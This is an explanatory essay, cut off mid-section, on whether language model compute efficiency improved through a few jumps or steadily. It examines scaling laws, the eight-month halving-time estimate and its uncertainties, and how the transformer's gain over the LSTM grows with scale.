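# Did language model efficiency improve in a few jumps or as a steady trend?

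## What an efficiency gain is, and what would count as a jump

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for each possible continuation, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by making these predictions repeatedly. Developers create a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over an equally enormous amount of text. Since 2012, better methods have reduced the arithmetic needed for a given quality of prediction by a factor that researchers usually put in the thousands or tens of thousands. This doesn't include the gains from faster and cheaper chips, which lower the price of each operation. Some researchers trace most of the reduction to a few events, while others see a steady flow of improvements.

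### Training, loss and FLOP

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it computes a probability for every token that might come next at each position in a text. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. These adjustments, repeated over billions of tokens, produce a working model. Developers call this phase pre-training. They usually follow it with further training to make the model a useful assistant, but the long-run estimates of efficiency deal mainly with pre-training.

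Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and 1% gives 4.61. The model's loss on a test text is the average over the text's tokens. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, about as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

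A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP per second, the usual measure of a chip's speed, is a different quantity. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

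Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity, giving loss as a function of model size, training data or compute. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last term is the error from limited data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of fitted values: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the one-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 2.58. Doubling both its parameters and its data, which quadruples the compute, lowers the loss to about 2.41.

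### Compute as the yardstick

A drop of 0.17 in loss is hard to interpret by itself, but the scaling law lets us convert it into compute. Suppose a new method lowers the same model's loss from 2.58 to 2.41 with no extra compute. According to the scaling law, the old method would have needed four times as much compute to reach 2.41, so the new method is a fourfold efficiency gain.

That factor, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more compute the older method needs to match the newer one's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measure performance at some compute C with and without the improvement, estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to catch up, and divide C′ by C. This ratio is useful partly because raw scores are hard to compare,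 since five percentage points on one test may reflect a much larger advance than five points on another. It also has a practical meaning for anyone who pays for training runs.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this approach to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, before the current debate about language models. They found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. AlexNet was their reference algorithm, the older method against which a study measures a gain. The measured gain also depends on how the reference algorithm was run. Hernandez and Brown note that if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes over the training images, the measured gain would have been 30x, even though the later networks would be the same.

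The rate of efficiency gains can be expressed as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half. Ho and colleagues estimate that it is about eight months for language models. A year then contains 12/8 = 1.5 halvings, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^1.5 = 2.83 each year. Over ten years, there would be 15 halvings, or a factor of roughly 33,000. If efficiency improved tenfold every year, the halving time would be 3.6 months.

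Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen older method. If a developer uses 10²³ FLOP and a method with a 5x gain, the effective compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount the older method would have needed for the same result. Researchers often use the "doubling time" of effective compute to mean the halving time above, but the two are equal only if the gain is the same for small and large runs.

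### Parallel lines and diverging lines

The measured rate of efficiency improvement may depend on the performance level chosen as the target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a note on Anson Ho's website, reproduces a comparison from image recognition in which the estimated halving time differed by an order of magnitude depending on the target accuracy.

Suppose we plot training compute on the horizontal axis and loss, minus its irreducible part, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by the same factor. If developers divide compute well between model size and data, the remaining loss falls as a power of compute, which appears on this graph as a straight line sloping downwards. The scaling exponent determines how steep the line is.

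A newer method adds a second line to the plot. If this line is parallel to the first and lies to its left, the horizontal gap between them is the same at every height. On a logarithmic axis, a constant gap is a constant ratio, so a method that halves the required compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP also halves it at 10²⁵, which makes the change scale-independent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture to introduce efficiency gains in an essay, then warns that the lines are not guaranteed to be parallel.

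If the newer line is steeper, the gap widens to the right, and the change is scale-dependent. Take an invented example in which the old method has a scaling exponent of 0.08, the new one has 0.10, and the lines meet at 10¹⁵ FLOP. At that size the switch gains nothing. With 10¹⁹ FLOP the new method reaches a loss for which the old one needs 10²⁰, a gain of 10x. With 10²³ FLOP it reaches a loss for which the old one needs 10²⁵, a gain of 100x. Nobody has improved the new method in between. (A gain can also shrink with scale, or vary because one of the lines is really a curve.)

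Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If a change is scale-independent, f is a constant, and one careful experiment at any size is enough to find it. If the change is scale-dependent, a small experiment can miss most of the gain, and researchers have to state the compute at which their result holds.

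Even then, the size of the gain can depend on the direction of the comparison, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* also points out. One can scale the old method up until it matches the new, or scale the new one down until it matches the old. The two answers agree when the lines are parallel, but they differ in the invented example. There, the old method needs 100 times more compute to match what the new one does with 10²³ FLOP, while the new method can match what the old one does with 10²³ FLOP using only about 40 times less compute. Both figures are correct, but people easily quote one as though it were the other.

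### Three senses of "sudden"

A jump can mean the sudden discovery of an idea, its sudden adoption, or a sudden rise in the measured efficiency curve. Discovery is the easiest to date. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in a single paper in 2017. Adoption happens when developers start using the idea in their own training runs, which can take years. Epoch AI points out in its essay that some laboratories have better methods and data than others at any moment. A curve that averages over many developers may therefore rise gradually after an abrupt invention because they switch at different times.

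Measured efficiency can rise gradually even if every developer adopts a new method at once. Suppose that the largest training runs use 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the two lines meet, on the day the new method is invented, that every developer adopts it that day, and that no further inventions follow. Suppose also that compute budgets then grow fourfold a year, close to the 4.1x that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. An analyst who compares each year's largest model with the old method finds no gain on the first day, a gain of 1.41x after one year and 2x after two, and exponential growth thereafter, with the gain doubling every two years. Yet the compute needed to reach any particular loss has not fallen since the day of the switch, and an analyst who uses the new method as the reference algorithm finds no progress.

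Gradual research can also look like a jump in the published record if a laboratory accumulates twenty small improvements and puts them all into one model. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the metric. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* contrasts perplexity, which declined fairly steadily, with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context length grew slowly until around 2022, then rose sharply after the introduction of FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main computations.

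AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a historical survey of technologies, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. In its worked example, a quantity that has been growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years substantial and one of a hundred years large.

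This test is very demanding when efficiency is already improving quickly. If compute requirements were already halving every eight months, an overnight gain of 10x would equal only about 27 months of progress, and a ten-year jump would require a gain of about 33,000x. If they had been halving every two years, the same 10x would equal more than six and a half years of progress, and 32x would be enough for ten. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on the rate of progress before it. The eight-month figure can't be used as that rate, because it comes from a fit to the whole period, including the events in dispute.

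### Log shares and the two readings

We can also compare a few large changes with many small ones by measuring how much of the total gain each supplied. Gains multiply, at least in the simplest case, so a 10x change and a 2x change together bring 20x, and there is no sensible way to divide that 20 between them by addition. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. A change's log share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier, and the shares add to 100%. The base-10 logarithms of 10, 2 and 20 are 1, 0.30 and 1.30, so the first change has a log share of 1/1.30, or 77%, and the second has 0.30/1.30, or 23%.

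Gains measured one at a time may not multiply to the gain from using all the changes together, because their effects can overlap. Log shares also change with scale. Suppose the 10x is the gain from the steeper line at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the 2x is the gain from a parallel shift. At the loss that the steeper method alone reaches with 10²³ FLOP, the 10x gain has grown to 100x, while the 2x gain is unchanged. The first gain's share therefore rises from 77% to 87%, and the second's falls from 23% to 13%.

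On the few-events reading, most of the total efficiency gain comes from a handful of changes, above all the transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. The gains from these changes grew with the size of training runs, so as budgets rose, the gains from a few discoveries appeared over many years of measured progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how an observer can mistake one algorithm's growing advantage over an old reference for the arrival of new algorithms.

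One view is that efficiency improves steadily because people keep inventing new methods. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a version of this view in 2025, which Steven Byrnes quotes and disputes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Amodei said that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute, and that many of these improve efficiency by about 1.2x, some by about 2x and a very few by about 10x. On this view, if enough people are searching, they find improvements often enough to keep the overall rate fairly regular, and the transformer is one unusually large improvement among many.

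## The estimate of a halving every eight months

The best-known evidence for a steady trend is the eight-month halving time. Ho and colleagues estimated it by fitting a single formula to test results for hundreds of language models, whereas Hernandez and Brown had retrained old and new models side by side for image recognition. The eight-month result therefore depends on the formula as well as the data, and the formula has a constant rate of improvement built into it.

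### The models and the test texts

Ho and colleagues started with over 400 models from about 200 papers. They could use about 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, for which they had the publication date, parameter count, training dataset size and perplexity on one of three standard texts. They measured perplexity themselves for 25 models. Two of the texts, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third, Penn Treebank, is an older collection. Researchers reported scores on these texts throughout the period, so a model from 2013 can be compared with one from 2023. In the main analysis, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from any one paper, because a paper can report many similar models that aren't independent observations.

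The scores are not perfectly comparable, because some details of training and testing affect perplexity more than a year of better methods, which Ho and colleagues estimate lowers it by around 10%. In one experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data reduced WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, the equivalent of more than three years of progress. Splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words can on its own lower perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues expect most of these differences to act as random noise. However, they think the switch to pieces of words probably appears in their data as a one-time change around the first GPT models, and may exaggerate the improvement at that point.

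### From the formula to a halving time

The formula is a scaling law with time added. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really has, and that both advantages grow exponentially:

effective parameters = N × e^(g₁t)

effective data = D × e^(g₂t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g₁ and g₂ are constant annual growth rates. Putting these quantities into the scaling law in place of N and D gives:

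L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

The irreducible loss E has disappeared because the data were too noisy to estimate it. The new coefficients are a = αg₁ and b = βg₂, so an analyst who has fitted all four can recover the growth rates as a/α and b/β. Compute is proportional to N times D, which means that the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The halving time is then:

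halving time = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

In the first version of the paper, the fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. Effective parameters therefore grow at a rate of 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90. The total is 0.96, which corresponds to a halving time of 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months because they refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data and took the median. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

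According to these coefficients, nearly all the improvement came from better use of data. But neither a nor b is significantly different from zero by itself. Resamples of the data that give a higher value for one tend to give a lower value for the other, so the total is more certain than either part. The fit supports an estimate of how fast compute efficiency improved, but it doesn't show whether newer methods made better use of parameters or of data. It also can't separate better use of text from better text.

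### How uncertain the rate is

The confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months covers a wide range of possible progress, because differences in halving time compound. Over nine years, a halving every 14.3 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 190, and a halving every 4.5 months by a factor of about 17 million.

The version that appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, gives a wider interval of around 2 to 22 months, at the 90% level. Its abstract still puts the halving time at about eight months. At the fast end of the interval, compute requirements would fall more than a hundredfold every year, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such estimates. At the slow end, requirements would fall by a factor of about 1.45 a year.

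Two changes produced the new numbers. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which shortened their preferred formula's estimate to 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. They also changed which results they pooled. They had used the ten fits that predicted best, several of which could be versions of the same formula. They now used one fit from each formula, so that disagreement between formulas counted for more. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months.

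The estimate also depends on the definition of training data. Ho and colleagues normally count the tokens in the training dataset, but some developers train on the same text many times. If D instead counts every token a model processed, including repeats, the NeurIPS estimate falls to 3.0 months. If they also assume a single pass wherever a paper doesn't give the number of passes, the estimate is 1.7 months and is no longer statistically distinguishable from no progress. Ho and colleagues distrust these results because repeated text has diminishing value, and some papers report hundreds of passes.

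Ho and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't need a scaling law. They found later models with about the same loss as a chosen model and measured how quickly the training compute fell. In the NeurIPS version, the halving time was 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months for models that matched another transformer called ALiBi. Both are longer than the 6.1 months from the preferred formula, though they fall within the wider interval. They don't rely on this method because few later models have both a matching score and a known training compute, and the result depends on which model is matched.

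### Whether the data or the formula is smooth

All of these estimates come from formulas with a constant rate of progress, so they would give a single rate whether or not the underlying improvements were smooth.

A fitted halving time of eight or nine months doesn't rule out jumps. Suppose that researchers made one improvement of 1,000x in the middle of 2017 and no others between the start of 2012 and the end of 2022. Suppose also that new models appear at an even pace and that we know the efficiency of each one exactly. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency would give a halving time of 8.8 months. It would also overstate the total gain as about 32,000x, because the best-fitting line through a step in the middle is steeper than a line from the starting level to the final one. This example is simpler than the real history, which certainly contains more than one improvement.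 Ho and colleagues' own estimates for the transformer are between 7x and 10x.

The preferred formula's good predictions don't rule out jumps in efficiency. The formula accounts for about 91% of the variation in results among models that Ho and colleagues left out of the fit, but most of that variation comes from differences in model and dataset size. Their reported errors imply that a formula with no algorithmic progress would still account for about 88%.

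Ho and colleagues tested for a break in the trend by allowing the rate of improvement to change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated halving time was always shorter after the cutoff, but usually only slightly, except with the 2017 cutoff, where the difference was very pronounced. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but warn that the test has too little statistical power to rule out weaker effects.

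The 2017 result is hard to interpret. The transformer is an obvious possible cause because it appeared in June of that year, but the earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset, the kind used in modern chatbots, dates from 2018. If transformers had caused the break, a cutoff at the start of 2018 should have shown it about as well, and the difference there was small. The dataset also has relatively few models from before 2017, which makes the earlier rate unreliable. The test is designed to find a change of rate, not a jump. If efficiency had risen tenfold overnight and then continued to improve at its old rate, the true rates before and after would be equal.

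A second set of tests concerns the scaling exponents, α and β. The preferred formula uses the same exponents for every model, which amounts to assuming that improvements are scale-independent. Ho and colleagues compared it with formulas that relax this assumption. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a formula to all the models but one, predicts the missing model's result, and repeats this for every model. The table gives each formula's lowest average squared error in the two versions of the paper.

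| Formula | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, same exponents for all models (preferred) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Constant rate, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Constant rate, exponents that change over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| Progress only through exponents that change over time | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| No progress over time, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
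| No progress, same exponents for all models | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

In the first version, the preferred formula was as good as any of these. Ho and colleagues still write in the NeurIPS version that it outperforms the alternatives with different or changing exponents, but their corrected data no longer support this. The formula with separate exponents for transformers has an error about 6% lower than the preferred one, and the formula with exponents that change over time is also slightly better. The differences are small, but they remove one reason for treating improvements as independent of scale.

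The table also contains evidence against the simplest version of the few-events reading, in which the transformer's different exponents explain all the progress. A formula with those exponents and no other progress predicts clearly worse than the formulas with a constant rate, so something else improved over time. Ho and colleagues add that when a formula allows both kinds of progress, the constant-rate part dominates and the exponents change very little. But the exponents in that formula drift gradually from year to year. None of the formulas includes several separate events, each with its own date and dependence on scale, so the tests can't compare that possibility with a steady rate.

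Removing the transformers is the most direct way to check whether the other models improved at the same pace. Ho and colleagues did this and found a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset, but the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed was growing, so the result is consistent with fast progress, no progress or decline. The corrected data were no more informative, with a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months.

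Ho and colleagues nevertheless prefer a roughly constant rate, for a reason that starts with the declining importance of algorithms. They divided the improvement between pairs of models into the parts due to scale and to better methods, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over the different orders in which one could add the factors. In the NeurIPS version, better use of data accounts for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to a 2016 model of a related type. It accounts for only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. (These are point estimates, which they offer as illustrations.)

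Ho and colleagues favour the explanation that algorithms kept improving at about the same rate, but their relative contribution shrank because compute grew so quickly. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the lead authors, summarised this view for MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Two other possible explanations are that the transformer was the pivotal invention and later ones mattered less, or that innovation was slowing down generally. Either would lead us to expect slower improvement after 2018, but the break test found a slightly faster rate.

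This argument depends on a break test that they themselves call underpowered. It also depends on a pivotal invention delivering its whole benefit at once, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may have arrived gradually as compute budgets grew.

### Where the 22,000x comes from

Ho and colleagues extrapolate from the halving time to estimate that better methods have reduced compute requirements by a factor of 22,000. They apply it to the nine years from 2014, the date of the earliest model in their dataset with a known training compute, to 2023. A halving every 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. The 8.4 months from the first version's preferred formula would give about 7,400x, and the 6.1 months from the corrected one would give about 210,000x.

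No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. Ho and colleagues say this is not surprising, because early researchers were unlikely to have trained language models with the very large amounts of compute that such a comparison needs. But they think it still raises questions about extrapolating the trend over many years.

More specifically, Ho and colleagues warn that some older techniques may stop helping as models grow, and that some recent ones may bring little or no benefit to very small models. Older designs can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales. A training run of 2014 size that used every modern method should therefore not be expected to match a 2014-style model trained with 22,000 times the compute. Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that this is possible, now or in the future. The 22,000x figure comes from multiplying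 improvements that were observed only over shorter periods and at the scales in use at the time.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

Even a perfectly steady rate would be hard to measure in these data, because methods improved while budgets grew. If the typical new model is both larger and better designed, its lower loss could come from either source. Epoch AI lists this among the main limitations in its summary of the work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids part of the problem by first estimating the effect of compute among models that share a training recipe. Ho and colleagues' dataset mixes many recipes, so they rely on differences in size among models from about the same time to estimate the effect of scale. They then attribute the remaining improvement over time to better methods.

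The method behind this estimate works only if large and small models from the same year use equally good methods on average. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that there is little reason to expect this. Laboratories differ in the quality of their algorithms, and they choose how much compute to use after seeing how well those algorithms perform in small experiments. The dataset doesn't record these differences in quality, so they distort how much scale appears to help.

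This distortion could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, perhaps because both require skilled engineers, their models will have a low loss for two reasons, but the fit will attribute it entirely to data. The estimated β will then be too high, and since the growth rate of effective data is b/β, the estimated rate of progress will be too low. If instead a laboratory with better methods can lead the market with a modest dataset and sees no need for a larger one, large datasets will tend to go with worse methods. The estimated β will then be too low, and the estimated rate of progress will be too high. Whitfill proves that the error has these directions under fairly mild conditions, but he does not claim to know which situation is the real one.

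To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He simplified the formula to its data term, set β to 0.37 and set the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half of what they had found. He then gave the models random differences in quality and ran 1,000 simulations for each degree of correlation between quality and dataset size. The estimated rate was only 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. A true halving time of 18 months would be estimated as more than four years in the first case and nine months in the second. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ, which nobody has measured.

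He also offers one piece of evidence that the real error is an overestimate. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the algorithm fixed are free of this selection problem, and they put β at around 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at 0.04. If the experimental value is right and their b is correct, the fit overstates progress in the use of data by a factor of about nine, and the halving time for data requirements is around seven years instead of nine months. (With the value of 0.28 in the scaling law quoted earlier, the factor would be seven.)

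The ninefold figure is probably much too high an estimate of the bias. Whitfill calls the argument behind it a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the cause may be the range of their data, since about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike. The missing irreducible loss could be another cause. If a model has a loss of 3.0 and 1.69 of that is irreducible, extra data can reduce only the other 1.31, so a formula without the irreducible part will give a smaller β. But it will also give a smaller b, in the same proportion, so the ratio b/β, which determines the rate of progress, will hardly change. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap in β, because adding an irreducible loss to the formula left their exponents almost unchanged.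 However, the irreducible loss in that fit was roughly zero for WikiText-103, so the formula was close to the original anyway.

Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't remove the selection problem, because the larger sample would contain the same correlation between methods and budgets. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the amount of compute, or observational data from cases where an outside event changed laboratories' compute but not their methods. Ho and colleagues also think experiments are better suited to measuring individual innovations, because their formula can't measure these reliably.

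## The replacement of the LSTM by the transformer

The strongest candidate for a jump in efficiency is the transformer's replacement of the LSTM, which was the leading design for language models before 2017. Estimates of the gain range from about 7x to more than 1,000x. The transformer would be one large improvement among many if the lowest estimates are right, but would account for most of the progress since 2012 if the highest are. Much of the disagreement is about whether the gain grows with the size of the training run.

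### How the two designs process text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time. It carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. At every step it combines the new token with the state, and components called gates control how much of the old state it keeps, overwrites and uses for the prediction. Any information from earlier in the text that the model will need later has to fit into that state.

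An LSTM processes a text one token at a time, so developers can't spread the work on one text across a chip's many processing units. They can train on many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many, especially if the texts are long. Connections between distant words are also hard to learn. If a word depends on another one 500 tokens earlier, the training signal has to pass back through 500 steps, and it tends to fade on the way.

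A transformer has no running state. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as:

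Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the training signal almost vanishes. After attention, a small network processes each position separately, and the model repeats these two operations over several layers.

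A chip can compute all the positions in a transformer layer at once, and information needs only one step to travel between any two of them. But attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens and w numbers per token, Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes about n²w operations and a recurrent layer about nw². In their smaller model w is 512, so an attention layer needs about a fifth as much computation as a recurrent layer for a 100-token text, but about twice as much for a 1,000-token one.

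A transformer therefore plausibly makes better use of long texts, since it has direct access to each earlier token, while an LSTM has to compress more and more text into a state of the same size. The transformer also makes it easier to use a large amount of compute, because many chips can share the work. This advantage doesn't count towards a compute-equivalent gain in FLOP, since parallel work finishes sooner but takes the same number of operations. It may still have mattered a great deal by making very large training runs practical, and Ho and colleagues say that their estimate could understate the transformer's importance for this reason.

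### What the transformer replaced

Attention is older than the transformer. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces it to 2014, when Bahdanau and colleagues added attention layers to recurrent networks. One recurrent network read the input and another wrote the output, while attention weights measured how relevant each input word was to the next output word. By 2017 attention was common in translation systems, but almost always alongside a recurrent network.

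In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. They built their model for translation, with an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. In 2018, Baevski and Auli adapted it to language modelling by keeping only the decoder. Removing the recurrent network was the decisive step, but the full change took about four years. The transformer gets credit for all of that change when it is compared with an LSTM that has no attention, but only for the later part when it is compared with the best recurrent systems of 2016.

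The transformer's estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on which older system it is compared with. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown first compared it with Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system made of LSTMs without attention, which took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller transformer in the 2017 paper matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 61x. They then compared the transformer with GNMT, Google's 2016 system, which combined LSTMs with attention and took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A transformer matched GNMT about 68% of the way through a run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of 9x. The two comparisons use different levels of translation quality, so the ratio of the two gains doesn't measure what attention contributed before 2017.

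Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate a gain of 20x to 50x from the training costs in the 2017 paper. However, the older models in their calculation are not LSTMs. They are ensembles of convolutional networks, another design for processing text. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, and each of these cost eight times as much to train as a single model. (Sanderson and colleagues also give one of the costs as the figure for English to French, when it is for English to German.)

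The choice of convolutional networks makes little difference, because the recurrent ensembles in the same table took about 50 times as much compute as transformers that translated better. The use of ensembles matters much more, because a single GNMT model took only six or seven times as much compute as a transformer that translated better, which is close to Hernandez and Brown's 9x.

### The experiment with small models

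Each of these translation figures comes from one or two systems, so they can't show whether the gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on C4, a large collection of web text. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards.

They trained three models: a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer with four later changes reversed, and a single-layer LSTM. All three used the same token vocabulary and the same recent optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The LSTM therefore benefited from some training methods developed after it.

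A comparison like this can easily go wrong if one design has a badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good rates separately for each design. They tried eight rates at each of 11 model widths in short trial runs, then fitted a formula that predicts the best rate for any size. They also trained the LSTM without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every scale tested.

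For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Increasing compute tenfold removes about 14% of the LSTM's remaining loss and about 19% of either transformer's, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

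Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77x at 2017 levels of compute. On their fitted curves, a 2017-style transformer has this advantage at about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is beyond the range of the experiment, because the largest transformer, with 40 training tokens per parameter, needed only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 29x estimate is also partly an extrapolation, because the LSTM's curve reaches a remaining loss of 2.5 at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM used only about 10¹⁷.

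### The gain as a function of compute

The fitted curves give the transformer's gain at any scale, if we assume that they continue unchanged. Let C_T be the compute of a 2017-style transformer and C_L the compute an LSTM needs to match it. At equal loss:

39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C_T^(−0.089)

Solving for C_L gives:

C_L = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C_T^(0.089/0.067) = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C_T^1.328

The gain is C_L divided by C_T:

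gain = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C_T^0.328

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gain is about 1,400x. Their own figure is 1,309x, slightly different because the published exponents are rounded. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer as developers first trained it, and a further factor of 3.7 to the later correction in how developers divided compute between model size and data.

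The curves also cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, below which the LSTM would be more efficient. Sanderson and colleagues likewise expect LSTMs to do better at small scales, where they think the overhead of attention outweighs its benefits.

The 1,400x figure fixes the transformer's compute. If we fix the LSTM's compute instead, the same curves give a much smaller gain:

| Compute held fixed (FLOP) | Gain if this is the transformer's compute | Gain if this is the LSTM's compute |
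|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14x | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ | 62x | 22x |
| 10²⁰ | 280x | 70x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400x | 230x |

Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition fixes the compute of the older method, which would make the gain about 230x. Their published figure of 1,309x fits only if we fix the transformer's compute instead. That convention is reasonable for a history of efficiency, because the large models of 2023 were transformers, and we want to know how much compute the old design would have needed to match them. But it requires a much longer extrapolation. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵. The transformer's curve has to hold for nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, and the LSTM's for more than eight.

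### Why Ho and colleagues find a gain of 7x

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain using 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, from their dataset of published models. They added a constant factor to their formula that multiplies the predicted loss if the model is a transformer. In the best fit, this factor reduced the loss by 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

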